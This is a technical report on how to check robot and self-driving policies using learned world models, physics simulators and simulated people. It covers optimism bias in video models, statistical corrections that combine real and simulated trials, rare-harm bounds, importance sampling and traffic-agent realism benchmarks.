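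All the models did worse over longer episodes. GE-Sim's combined score fell from 86.1 over the first 10 seconds to 63.4 over 120 seconds, and the other models finished between 26.7 and 35.1. Each score is an average over the whole run so far, so the last seconds must be worse than the average. Cosmos 3 was second for the first minute, but IRASim had overtaken it by 70 seconds, so a short test can favour the wrong model. GE-Sim had an advantage because its developers had pretrained it on data from an earlier AgiBot robot. Its lead was much smaller on YAM, a different make of robot.

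Errors grow because a video model generates a few seconds at a time and uses the end of each clip as the start of the next. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) chained 20 to 30 clips for each episode. If each clip had a 2 per cent chance of misplacing an object, and nothing corrected the mistake, about 40 per cent of 25-clip episodes would end with an object in the wrong place. In their tests, general video generators often began plausibly, but within 40 seconds the camera view had drifted or objects were no longer recognisably the same.

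Duan and colleagues replayed recorded actions, so the robot never responded to a false image. In a closed loop, if the simulator shows an apple in the gripper when the real apple would still be on the table, the policy will move the gripper towards the bowl instead of trying the grasp again. The rest of the run then tests behaviour that would not have occurred in reality.

### The right success rate for the wrong reasons

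In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied closed-loop runs in seven world models. They mainly compared these with runs in RoboTwin, a physics simulator for two-armed robots, so this comparison measures agreement with another simulator, not with reality. They ran five policies 50 times on each of 20 tasks, for a total of 5,000 reference runs. Experts then labelled how and at what stage each failed run went wrong. The researchers also repeated the reference runs from the same starting scenes to see how much the results varied by chance.

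| | DW05, best on success rates | All seven models | RoboTwin repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.597 | −0.307 to 0.597 | 0.942 |
| Correlation of failures at each stage | 0.052 | −0.123 to 0.095 | 0.903 |
| Error in frequency of failure types | 15.9 points | 15.9 to 33.5 points | 6.1 points |

Each correlation is the average of the correlations within individual tasks. This is a harder test than correlating each policy's average over all tasks, where errors on different tasks can cancel out. The model that best matched the success rates still gave almost no indication of which policies failed at which stage. The failure types in the last row are planning failures, in which the robot chooses the wrong target or order of steps, and execution failures, in which it tries the right step but fails to carry it out.

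In one task, the robot had to arrange blocks by size. One policy failed to grasp the small block in 66 per cent of reference runs and failed to place a block in 16 per cent. In DreamDojo's videos, the figures were 6 and 46 per cent. Optimism bias could explain the difference, because a policy whose missed grasps looked successful would have carried on and failed later. The experiment didn't test this. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would have worked on placing instead of grasping, and one who relied on VLA-Arena would also have worked on the wrong problem.

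The researchers also chose 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 points. The seven models understated the change in 400 of the 420 comparisons. When the researchers turned a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees, one policy's success rate in RoboTwin fell from 100 per cent to zero. Four models predicted an improvement, one no change, and two a drop of only 20 points. Models probably understate ordinary changes less often, because choosing pairs with large changes left more room to understate a change than to overstate it, but large changes are the important ones to find in a safety test.

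### Retraining on altered actions

In their method, CureWM, Xu and colleagues train a model on pairs that ordinary recordings lack, in which different actions from the same situation have different outcomes. They take a successful demonstration and alter its actions from a chosen moment on, using MiraBench's six disturbances at several strengths. Next, they run the altered actions in a physics simulator or on a real arm and record whether the task succeeds. They then continue training an existing model on these runs, both successes and failures, alongside its original data.

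In the main test they retrained Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images and gives them a value that reflects progress towards success. They counted any value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. The added data were 242 failures and 580 successes from LIBERO-Goal, one of four groups of tasks in LIBERO. For comparison, they gave another copy of the model the same amount of extra training on the original data alone. These are the results for new runs from LIBERO-Goal and from LIBERO-10, a group of longer tasks that contributed no altered runs to the training:

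| | Goal, original data | Goal, CureWM | LIBERO-10, original data | LIBERO-10, CureWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures called successes (optimism) | 79.6% | 30.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Successes called failures (false alarms) | 31.0% | 38.0% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| AUROC | 0.495 | 0.743 | 0.483 | 0.493 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On LIBERO-Goal, CureWM cut the number of missed failures from 385 to 146 out of 484 (30 per cent), while false alarms rose from about 371 to about 454 out of 1,196. That is a real improvement, but the 30 per cent comes from the best of four training runs. The other three missed between 38 and 43 per cent of failures, and the average across all four was 38 per cent.

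The LIBERO-Goal figures also show that a model can match the overall success rate without being able to predict which runs will succeed. With the original data, the model predicted success in about 72 per cent of test runs, close to the actual 71 per cent, but it separated successes from failures no better than guessing. After CureWM, its predictions for individual actions improved, but its estimate of the success rate became much worse, falling to about 53 per cent.

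On LIBERO-10, optimism was low because the model predicted failure for almost every run. After CureWM, it predicted success in about 11 of 690 runs, and 9 of those 11 actually failed. A program that always predicted failure would have no optimism bias, but it could not tell a safe action from an unsafe one.

The model may underpredict success because of how it calculates values. During training, a success that is n steps away has a value of 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 0.5 at 69 steps. Early in a long task, even a correct prediction of success can therefore fall below the threshold. But lowering the threshold would not fix these predictions, because AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was also close to 0.5.

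Another experiment shows how a developer could lower optimism without improving the model. Xu and colleagues labelled all the altered training runs as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. On failures from the training data, optimism fell to 10.3 per cent, compared with 16.9 per cent with correct labels, but the average value for successful actions was only 0.147.

CureWM improved the model's videos less than its values. On the first 231 test failures, optimism in the values fell from 72.7 to 28.1 per cent, while the share of predicted images that looked more like success than failure fell from 55.8 to 45.0 per cent. This matters to developers who judge a policy by watching the videos.

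The researchers also retrained Ctrl-World, the video model that Jain and colleagues had found hard to score, for a real arm that picks up a cup. They tested it on 30 failing sequences of actions. By a measure of image similarity, 27 of the predictions counted as successes after training on successful demonstrations alone, and 10 did after CureWM. Three outside raters who watched predictions for 15 of the failures judged that 8 looked successful before the retraining and none did afterwards. These results are encouraging, but they cover one robot and small samples, and the improvement for cups did not clearly carry over to picking up a cube.

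### Would more failure data solve the problem?

Many developers expect better data and larger models to reduce these errors. Jeon and colleagues, for example, expect larger models and better modelling of interactions to help when the robot handles objects. *ProWorld* (2026) added failed runs from a physics simulator because successful demonstrations contain so few mistakes.

There is some good evidence for this view. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a model that learns how failures unfold. For six policies, each with the same 90 real sessions, its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones at 0.983, with an MMRV of 0.002. In *DreamTrue* (2026), further training on what would happen under different actions reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator. The comparison model often showed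 successes after failed grasps. For a policy that actually succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the fitted lines give a predicted success rate of about 18 per cent for the comparison model and about 9 per cent for DreamTrue.

However, both tests gave the model complete action sequences, so no policy had to respond to a false image. Both results also concern success rates, which can be right even when individual predictions are wrong. To show that the gap has closed, developers would need to run policies in a closed loop and report missed failures and false alarms separately.

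Larger models have not reliably helped. DreamDojo showed fewer failures with 14 billion parameters than with 2 billion, but Ma and colleagues found that a 5-billion-parameter video generator scored slightly higher than a 22-billion-parameter one on an average of automatic quality measures. They recommend training on broad footage of physical events as well as robot recordings, and giving the model a lasting memory of the first image. In their tests, drawing the robot's intended movements as maps aligned with the image more than doubled the accuracy of the arm's path. However, WorldOracle's results suggest that a model can simulate the arm accurately and still get the object wrong.

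Including failures in the training data hasn't been enough either. About 20 per cent of the attempts in WorldOracle's training data for the AgiBot robot were failed or poor, yet the models still did badly on objects. Cosmos Policy's original data included 300 failed runs among 2,000 records, but the model classified four out of five failures on LIBERO-Goal as successes. When Xu and colleagues repeated those failed runs to add 822 more records, that share fell only to 78.3 per cent.

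The kind of failure seems to matter more. Xu and colleagues compared training on 140 failures from altered demonstrations with training on 140 new failures from a policy's own runs. They kept the number of failures per task, the successful runs and the length of training the same. Optimism was 46.9 per cent with the altered demonstrations and 66.9 per cent with the policy's own failures. The average difference between the values for successes and failures was 0.124 with the altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the policy's own failures. But the test failures also came from altered demonstrations, which gave that kind of training an advantage.

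A model may also miss a type of failure that is absent from its training data. When Xu and colleagues removed early releases from the altered training data, optimism about early releases in one group of runs still fell from 51.6 to 22.6 per cent. When they removed wrist tilts instead, optimism about wrist tilts rose from 57.6 to 69.7 per cent. Developers can therefore expect failure data to help with the failures it contains, but they have to test for other kinds separately.

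If the same model predicts outcomes and controls the robot, the retraining can also make it worse at control. In a simulated kitchen, one version of Cosmos Policy opened a drawer in 28 of 30 attempts before retraining on altered grasps, and in 17 of 30 after 5,000 retraining steps. After longer retraining, it succeeded in 26 of 30.

CureWM is hard to use for the hospital corridor mainly because it depends on running the altered actions. A developer can safely have an arm drop a cup 100 times, but can't have a robot brake too late in front of patients to record what happens. The developer could use padded dummies or a physics simulator instead, but the learned model would then inherit any errors in how the dummies or simulated people respond.

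## How many real trials can a simulator save?

A developer who needs a success rate, not just a ranking of policies, can correct a simulator with a small number of real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this, called SureSim. It adapts prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines a few careful measurements with many predictions that are easier to obtain. For example, people might label a limited number of galaxy images as spiral or not, while a computer vision model labels many more. SureSim uses real trials in place of the human labels and simulated runs in place of the model's labels.

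### Correcting the simulated average

Let Y be the robot's real score in some situation and f its score in a simulated copy of that situation, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average real score is the average simulated score plus the simulator's average error:

E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y − f]

The developer can estimate the first term without touching the robot, by averaging N simulated runs. The second term needs real trials, but only n of them, each paired with a simulated run from the same starting point:

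estimate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

Suppose the robot succeeds in 75 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 further pairs of real and simulated runs, it succeeds 30 times in reality and 38 times in simulation, so the simulated success rate is 16 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate of the real success rate is 75 − 16 = 59 per cent.

This estimate is right on average, however bad the simulator is. If the simulator showed success every time, its contributions would cancel and leave the average of the real trials. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) therefore needs no assumptions about the system that supplies the predictions. But a poor simulator may not make the estimate any more precise.

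The method makes strong assumptions. The developer must sample situations independently from the same distribution the robot will meet in use, and choose at random which ones to run for real. The simulator must also stay fixed, because a developer who tunes it until it matches the 50 pairs will see smaller errors in those pairs than in other situations.

The choice of situations matters most. Suppose the corridor robot will make half its deliveries at busy times, and the simulator overstates its success rate by 5 points in a quiet corridor and 30 points in a busy one. The hospital prefers to host trials on quiet mornings, so the developer runs all 50 pairs then and subtracts 5 points from the simulated success rate. If that rate averages 90 per cent over both conditions, the developer will estimate a real rate of 85 per cent, when it is actually 72.5 per cent. More simulated runs would only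 narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. Even a representative sample can go out of date if people change their behaviour once the robot arrives.

### What 1,000 simulated runs are worth

The variance of an estimate measures how much it would change if the developer repeated the whole exercise. For n real trials alone it is Var(Y)/n. For the combined estimate it is:

Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N

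Simulated runs are easy to repeat, so N can be large, which makes the last term small. The simulator then saves real trials only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do.

Two invented simulators each have 50 pairs and 1,000 further simulated runs. The robot's real success rate is 60 per cent in both cases.

| | Rough simulator | Close simulator |
|---|---|---|
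| Both succeed | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Only the real robot succeeds | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Only the simulated robot succeeds | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Both fail | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Variance of real outcomes | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.2275 | 0.102 |
| Real trials that would be equally precise | 51 | 107 |

With the rough simulator, the difference Y − f is +1 in 5 per cent of pairs, −1 in 20 per cent and 0 in the rest. Its mean is −0.15 and its mean square is 0.25, so its variance is 0.25 − 0.15² = 0.2275, nearly as large as the variance of the real outcomes. The combined estimate has a variance of 0.2275/50 + 0.1875/1,000, or about 0.00474, compared with 0.0048 for the 50 real trials alone. Although the simulator matches the real outcome in 75 per cent of pairs, the 1,000 simulated runs add less information than one more real trial would.

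The close simulator agrees with the real trials 89 per cent of the time, and the same number of simulated runs more than doubles the value of those trials. It overstates the success rate by 9 points, but the pairs correct this error because it is consistent. They can't remove the scatter in individual runs, so even an unlimited number of simulated runs would make the 50 pairs worth only about 118 real trials.

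### SureSim on a real arm

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim with a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Software built a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. The researchers scored each real run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. They tested one policy that had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, using other objects in place of the tomato. They also tested π0, a generalist policy, after further training on seven objects. For each test, they repeatedly drew 60 pairs from a larger set of results and averaged over the draws.

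| | Tomato policy | π0, four starting positions | π0, without the hardest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Correlation between paired scores | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of the difference | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Real trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

For the tomato policy, simulated tests on 700 more objects reduced the width of the 90 per cent confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so reaching 0.160 with real trials alone would have taken about 80 of them.

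According to the variance formula, those 60 pairs should have been worth more than 100 real trials. SureSim saves less because its intervals come with a guarantee that holds for any number of trials, as long as the sampling assumptions hold and the scores have known limits. The guarantee comes from testing every possible average score by placing imaginary bets against it. If a candidate is the true average, the bets against it have at most a one in ten chance of ever multiplying the stake by ten. The method discards any candidate whose bets reach that multiple, and the remaining candidates form the 90 per cent interval. This caution is reasonable when a developer has only 60 trials.

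In the third test, the simulator didn't help. Without the hardest starting position, π0 almost always succeeded on the real arm, and the few variations in its score were unrelated to those in the simulator. Subtracting the simulated scores therefore added noise, and the variance of the difference was twice that of the real scores. A developer can check for this after a few pairs, before running thousands of simulations.

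The experiments also show that the sampling assumption is hard to meet. No collection contains thousands of real objects with matching 3D models, so Badithela and colleagues took the extra simulated objects from a separate library, after removing kinds that had no counterpart among the real ones. In the four-position test, π0 averaged 0.82 in simulation on the models of the real objects, but 0.77 on the library objects. This difference lowered the combined estimate to about 0.78, compared with an average of 0.83 in the real trials. The correction is useful if the library represents the objects the robot will encounter, but if the 120 real objects represent them better, as the researchers assumed, the extra simulations moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

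*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the two-part estimate with scenes reconstructed by Gaussian splatting. Better reconstructions could reduce the scatter between paired runs, except for the part caused by chance differences between the real robot's runs.

### Giving the simulator less weight

Researchers in automated driving have reached almost the same estimate through control variates, an older technique in which a quantity that is easy to measure helps to steady the estimate of one that is hard to measure. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated scores by a weight β:

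estimate = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − βfᵢ) + (β/N) Σ fⱼ

A weight of 0 ignores the simulator, and a weight of 1 gives the estimate used for the two invented simulators. With the best weight, the variance is:

(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores across pairs. For the rough simulator, ρ is 0.47 and the best weight is about 0.5, which makes the 50 pairs as informative as 63 real trials instead of 51. For the close simulator, ρ is 0.78 and the equivalent number of real trials rises from 107 to 118.

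Because the formula uses the square of ρ, a moderate correlation saves little. With unlimited simulated runs, a ρ of 0.5 saves a quarter of the real trials and 0.9 saves 81 per cent. Most studies of robot arms report correlations for policies' average scores, which hide the scatter between individual runs. A simulator can therefore rank policies almost perfectly and still save few trials when a developer wants to know how often one policy succeeds.

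Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, tested the method on recordings of a self-driving car. Their simulator rebuilt each recorded scene and ran the same driving policy in it. Across 138 events at intersections, the real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. Adding 781 simulated events cut the variance by 83 per cent. Matching this with real driving alone would have taken 807 events. A perfect simulator would have done only a little better, making the 138 pairs and 781 simulations worth 919 real events.

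This is a far larger saving than SureSim's, but the task was probably easier. The distance to the nearest car depends heavily on where the other cars were, and the simulator copied their positions from the recording. In grasping, a few millimetres may decide whether the robot succeeds or fails. The average distance to other cars also doesn't show how often the car hits one.

Luo and colleagues' test with a four-legged robot was much less successful. They compared how closely the real and simulated robots followed commands to move at a given speed. Across 200 pairs of real and simulated tests, the correlation was only 0.07, so the simulator was almost useless as it stood. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a small model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They say that matching the result without simulation would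 have taken 38 per cent more real tests, but that figure doesn't count the 50 pairs used to train the model. The variance fell by about 6 per cent, which 12 more real trials would have achieved.

The weight can also add error, because the developer has to estimate it from the same few pairs. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated when this error outweighs the benefit of using the simulator. For normally distributed scores and a very large number of predictions, the correlation between simulated and real scores must be above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.14 for 50 pairs and 0.24 for 20. Below that, the developer would do better to ignore the simulator.

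A developer may not notice that the estimate has become worse, because the usual formula treats the estimated weight as exact. Mani and colleagues prove that the resulting confidence interval is always narrower than the one from real trials alone, even when the estimate is worse. On protein structure data, with 20 measurements and a correlation of 0.81, only 87 per cent of the intervals contained the true value, which was below the intended rate. Estimating the weight on one half of the pairs and applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves, largely fixes this, but it raises the minimum correlation needed with 50 pairs to 0.21.

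Badithela and colleagues make a similar objection to Sim2Val, whose intervals use an estimated variance that may be too low when there are few pairs. They checked this by treating one simulator as reality and another, with different lighting, as the simulator, and compared the intervals with the average of 400 further runs. The control-variate intervals were narrow, but they seemed to miss that average more often as the number of simulated runs grew. The average is itself uncertain, so this result suggests a problem but doesn't prove it. Control variates are probably good enough for choosing between two versions of a policy, but SureSim's wider intervals are the better choice for showing that a robot is safe to release.

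### Harms too rare to appear in the trials

A robot fit to work among people should almost never hurt anyone, so nearly all its real trials will end without harm. If each trial causes harm with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without harm, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For small p, that is −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use this bound for side effects that did not occur in a trial.

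To show that the corridor robot hits someone in fewer than 1 in 10,000 deliveries, the developer therefore needs about 30,000 deliveries without a collision. At 40 a day, that takes more than two years. If one collision occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000. The deliveries must also be independent, which they aren't quite if the robot keeps meeting the same 20 nurses, who have learned to keep out of its way.

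The numbers are far larger for cars. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports their estimate that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show a death rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. That is more than the nearly 200 million miles that Waymo reports for its driverless cars.

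Plain simulation is also slow at finding rare events. Estimating a probability p to within a relative error ε takes about 1/(pε²) runs, so estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 to within 10 per cent takes about a million. Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then giving them less weight. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in the corridor and q(x) is its probability in the test, a collision in situation x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1.

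Suppose a visitor steps out of a doorway in front of the robot in 1 of every 1,000 simulated deliveries, the robot hits the visitor in a tenth of those cases, and no other collisions occur. The simulated collision rate is then 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 plain runs would have about a one in ten chance of containing any collision. If the developer makes a visitor step out in half of the runs, 1,000 runs produce about 50 collisions. Each counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a collision, so the estimated rate is about 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Plain simulation would need about half a million runs to be as precise.

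Real systems have many more variables, and nobody knows in advance which combinations are dangerous. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used a program to search for them. The study simulated a self-driving car among five others on a stretch of motorway in California, with drivers modelled on recorded traffic. After each batch of runs, the program shifted the starting positions, speeds and driving styles towards those that had brought the cars closest to a collision. It ended up boxing the car in and speeding up the cars behind it by 20 per cent. The search produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation.

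*Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) combines importance sampling with control variates. It draws situations from a mixture of several test distributions and uses regression to estimate an adjustment for the differences between them. If any of the distributions is ideal, the best adjustment removes all the variance, but that adjustment is hard to estimate when a situation has many variables.

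Importance sampling can also miss a whole type of accident. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this with a simple example. Harm occurs if a number drawn from the standard normal distribution is above 4 or below −3, which has a probability of about 1 in 700. A developer who knows only about the harm above 4 might draw test values centred on 4, which would practically never fall below −3. The estimate would then be about 1 in 32,000, more than 40 times too low, but the usual measure of error would be small because the test results would agree with one another.

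O'Kelly and colleagues' results may contain a mild case of this. They compared four estimates from 100,000 targeted runs with the results of 1.3 million plain ones. Three of the four were lower, one of them by about two and a half standard errors, though that could still be chance. To address the problem, Arief and colleagues train a classifier that encloses every dangerous situation, along with some safe ones, and then calculate an upper bound on the rate of harm. Their guarantee depends on assumptions about the shape of the danger zone.

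### Why a few pairs can't correct a rare error

All of these methods estimate how often harm occurs in the simulator. If visitors step out in 1 of every 1,000 simulated deliveries but 1 of every 200 real ones, the corridor robot's true collision rate is five times the estimate, and more simulated runs will not reveal the error. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities are meaningful only if the model of ordinary traffic is accurate. They also note that their recordings contain no information about how people react to a self-driving car.

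Prediction-powered inference corrects a simulator's ordinary errors, but not its errors about events that never occur in the pairs. Suppose the real robot hits someone in 1 of every 1,000 deliveries and the simulated robot never does. Fifty pairs would include no collision 95 per cent of the time. The real and simulated results would then match in every pair, so the correction and its estimated variance would both be zero. A developer who relied on the variance formula would report a collision rate of zero, with no uncertainty.

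A correct calculation has to allow for collisions that the simulator misses. The real collision rate can't be higher than the simulated rate plus the miss rate, which is the share of all real trials in which a collision occurs but doesn't appear in the matching simulated run. If n random pairs of real and simulated runs contain no misses, the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n, or 6 per cent for 50 pairs. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 pairs with no misses, which is as many real trials as the developer would need without a simulator.

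The developer can do better by staging dangerous situations in reality. Luo and colleagues suggest treating deliberately chosen trials as a form of importance sampling. For example, if a padded dummy moves out of a doorway in front of the real robot 300 times without a collision, the upper bound on the probability of a collision in that situation is 1 per cent. If observers find that visitors step out in 1 of every 1,000 deliveries, the bound on such collisions is 1 in 100,000 deliveries. The trials take a few days instead of years. However, the bound holds only if the dummy moves as a visitor would, and it excludes collisions that start in other ways, such as when the laser scanner misses a glass door.

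## How can simulated people be checked against real ones?

Every simulated person in the corridor has to move as a real one would. Simulated people are harder to check than simulated brakes because real people differ from one another and react to whoever is in front of them. A developer can run four tests on simulated people, each usually harder to pass than the last.

In the individual test, the developer compares what a simulated person does, such as which side of a trolley a nurse passes, with what a real person did in the same situation. In the spread test, the developer checks whether a simulated group varies as much as a real one, for example in speed or caution. The interaction test covers how people respond to one another. Two simulated visitors can each walk at a realistic speed and still fail this test by entering a narrow doorway at the same moment. In the novelty test, the simulated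 people meet something that was not in the data, such as the robot.

Errors in the spread of simulated behaviour are easy to overlook because the average can still be right. Suppose people take 1 second on average to notice the robot and step aside, with a standard deviation of 0.25 seconds, and the robot hits anyone who takes longer than 1.5 seconds. If reaction times follow a normal distribution, about 23 people in 1,000 are too slow. A simulator with the same average but only 70 per cent of the real spread would put the figure at about 2 in 1,000.

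If a robot mostly meets strangers, its simulator doesn't have to match each individual closely. The hospital can use a simulator that predicts how many visitors will stop suddenly, even if it can't predict which ones will.

### Two rules that fit the same records

Records of people among people often can't show how they will treat a robot. Suppose that whenever two people meet in the corridor, each moves 30 centimetres to the side, and that they need the full 60 centimetres to pass without touching. In one simulator, walkers always move 30 centimetres. In another, they move as far as it takes to bring the total to 60. One formula covers both:

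s = 30 + b(30 − o)

Here s is how far a walker moves aside, o is how far the other party moves, and b is 0 for the fixed rule and 1 for the flexible one. In the records o is always 30 centimetres, so the term containing b disappears and both rules fit perfectly. If a robot then comes down the corridor and does not move aside, o is 0. Under the fixed rule, the walkers move 30 centimetres and the robot hits them, while under the flexible rule they move 60 centimetres and pass safely.

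Real records vary, but often too little to tell the two rules apart. Suppose o has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, people's own movements scatter by 10 centimetres around the rule, and the developer has 100 recorded passings. The standard error of b is then about 10/(2 × √100) = 0.5, so the 95 per cent confidence interval includes both rules. If the developer instead sends a robot past 100 people, keeping its course for half of them and moving 60 centimetres aside for the rest, the standard deviation of o rises to 30 centimetres and the standard error falls to about 0.03. The developer also no longer has to assume that people treat robots as they treat each other.

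### Scoring simulated traffic against recordings

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the first public contest for simulated road users. Entrants receive about a second of recorded movement for up to 128 road users, including cyclists and pedestrians, and produce 32 versions of the next 8 seconds. Waymo supplied the recordings and employs everyone who wrote the paper.

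The organisers compare these versions with what really happened on nine measures. Four describe each road user's motion (speed, acceleration and the equivalents for turning). Three concern other objects (distance to the nearest one, time to collision and actual collisions), and two concern the road (distance to its edge and leaving it). For each measure, the organisers sort the simulated values into a histogram and look up the probability of the recorded value. They then average over time on a logarithmic scale:

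m = exp[(1/T) Σ log pₜ]

T is the number of moments and pₜ is the simulated probability of the value recorded at time t. Suppose three quarters of a simulated pedestrian's speeds are around walking pace and the rest are near zero. Then m is 0.75 if the real pedestrian walked throughout, 0.25 if she stood still throughout, and √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.43, if she walked for half the time. The final score is a weighted average of the nine measures, in which collisions and leaving the road count double.

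A simulator can therefore score well without predicting exactly what each person will do, as long as it gives the real outcome a reasonable probability. The score mainly tests the spread of simulated behavior, with some information about interactions. In 2023, simulated road users that kept their speed and direction scored 0.287, and the winning entry scored 0.645. Even 32 copies of the real recording scored 0.722, because a road user's speed changes over 8 seconds, which spreads the histogram over several values.

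Scores from different years aren't directly comparable because the scoring has changed since 2023. For example, *RLFTSim* (2026) notes that earlier versions did not include traffic-light violations. This caveat applies to later scores that look better than the recording's, such as the 0.7855 that *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists for a model called SMART-R1 on the 2025 leaderboard.

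A high realism score does not guarantee competent driving either. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving had the highest realism score, 0.755, but it collided more often and completed fewer tasks than two models that had learned mostly by driving among copies of themselves. The better of those two scored 0.725 on realism.

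### When the car departs from the recording

The main weakness of the Waymo score is that the entrant's software controls the self-driving car as well as everyone around it. If the software predicts that the car will turn left, it makes the car turn left and moves the other road users accordingly. When a developer tests a new driving policy, that policy controls the car instead.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, therefore took the car out of the simulator's hands. They collected 2,636 scenes in which the car changes lane, takes a different turning, speeds up or slows down, unlike the car in the recording. When they replayed the other road users' recorded movements around the altered car, 83 per cent of the scenes contained a collision. They then let six learned simulators control the other road users, and counted those that hit the car and were at fault:

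| Simulator | Average distance from the recording | Collisions per scene, simulator controls the car | Collisions per scene, car departs from the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.010 | 0.141 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |

All six simulators reacted to the altered car to some extent, since they had fewer collisions than a replay of the recording, which had 0.98 per scene. But how closely a simulator matched the recording was a poor guide to how well it reacted. CTG stayed closer to the recording than MTR but had four times as many collisions with the altered car. The three simulators closest to the recording had 11 to 15 times as many collisions as when they controlled the car themselves, although part of the increase must be because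 the altered car drove more dangerously.

A developer who optimises the realism score may even make the simulator less reactive. Simulated road users who update their plans often can respond sooner to an unexpected move, but small errors build up faster. In the Waymo contest, one forecasting model's realism score fell from 0.575 to 0.338 when it updated ten times a second instead of twice. With the altered cars, however, Zhang and colleagues found that updating more than once a second generally helped.

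Their benchmark still isn't a full novelty test, because it measures whether the simulated drivers respond safely, not whether they respond as people would. Nobody recorded real drivers reacting to the altered car. *ReactDrive* (2026), which generates driving video, addresses the same gap by asking people to compare its road users' reactions with those of a competing model. They preferred ReactDrive's in 96 per cent of comparisons. Such judgments can catch absurd behaviour, but a viewer may find a prompt, tidy swerve more plausible than the late, clumsy one a real driver would make.

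The choice of simulated drivers can also change which policy looks best. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Hagedorn and colleagues, who replaced rule-following traffic with learned traffic. The driving policies scored lower among the learned drivers, and their ranking changed. The 2026 paper says some of the change may come from scores that penalise any departure from the human recording, however well the car drives. Montali and colleagues call drivers that follow hand-written rules too accommodating, while *nuPlan-R* (2025) found that they reacted late in complex traffic because they watch only the vehicle ahead.

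### A driver taken by surprise

Emergencies are rare in traffic recordings, so Schumann, Engström and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Waymo built a simulated driver from theories of perception and attention (*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, 2026). The driver keeps predicting what another vehicle might do and rates its own plan against a set of preferences, such as avoiding a crash, staying in lane and not braking hard. The worse the plan looks, the faster "surprise" accumulates. Once the total reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan, so it responds sooner to a danger that grows quickly.

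The researchers also gave the driver some human limits. It notices that a car ahead is braking only when the car's image grows fast enough. It expects others to obey the traffic rules until they break them, and it can consider only a limited number of plans. In one run, the driver was following 1.5 seconds behind another car at 15 metres per second when that car braked hard. The driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 to move its foot to the brake, for a total of 1.4 seconds.

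Schumann and colleagues set their simulated driver's parameters by hand, using human data on two emergencies: a car ahead that brakes and an oncoming car that swerves across. They then tested the driver, without changing the parameters, on a third emergency, in which another car at an intersection turned right into the driver's path without giving way. That car set off from the stop line in one version and never stopped in the second. The human data for each version came from 26 people in a driving simulator. Both the people and the simulated driver avoided most collisions when the other car had stopped first and often crashed when it hadn't. The simulated driver's median reaction times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of the people's.

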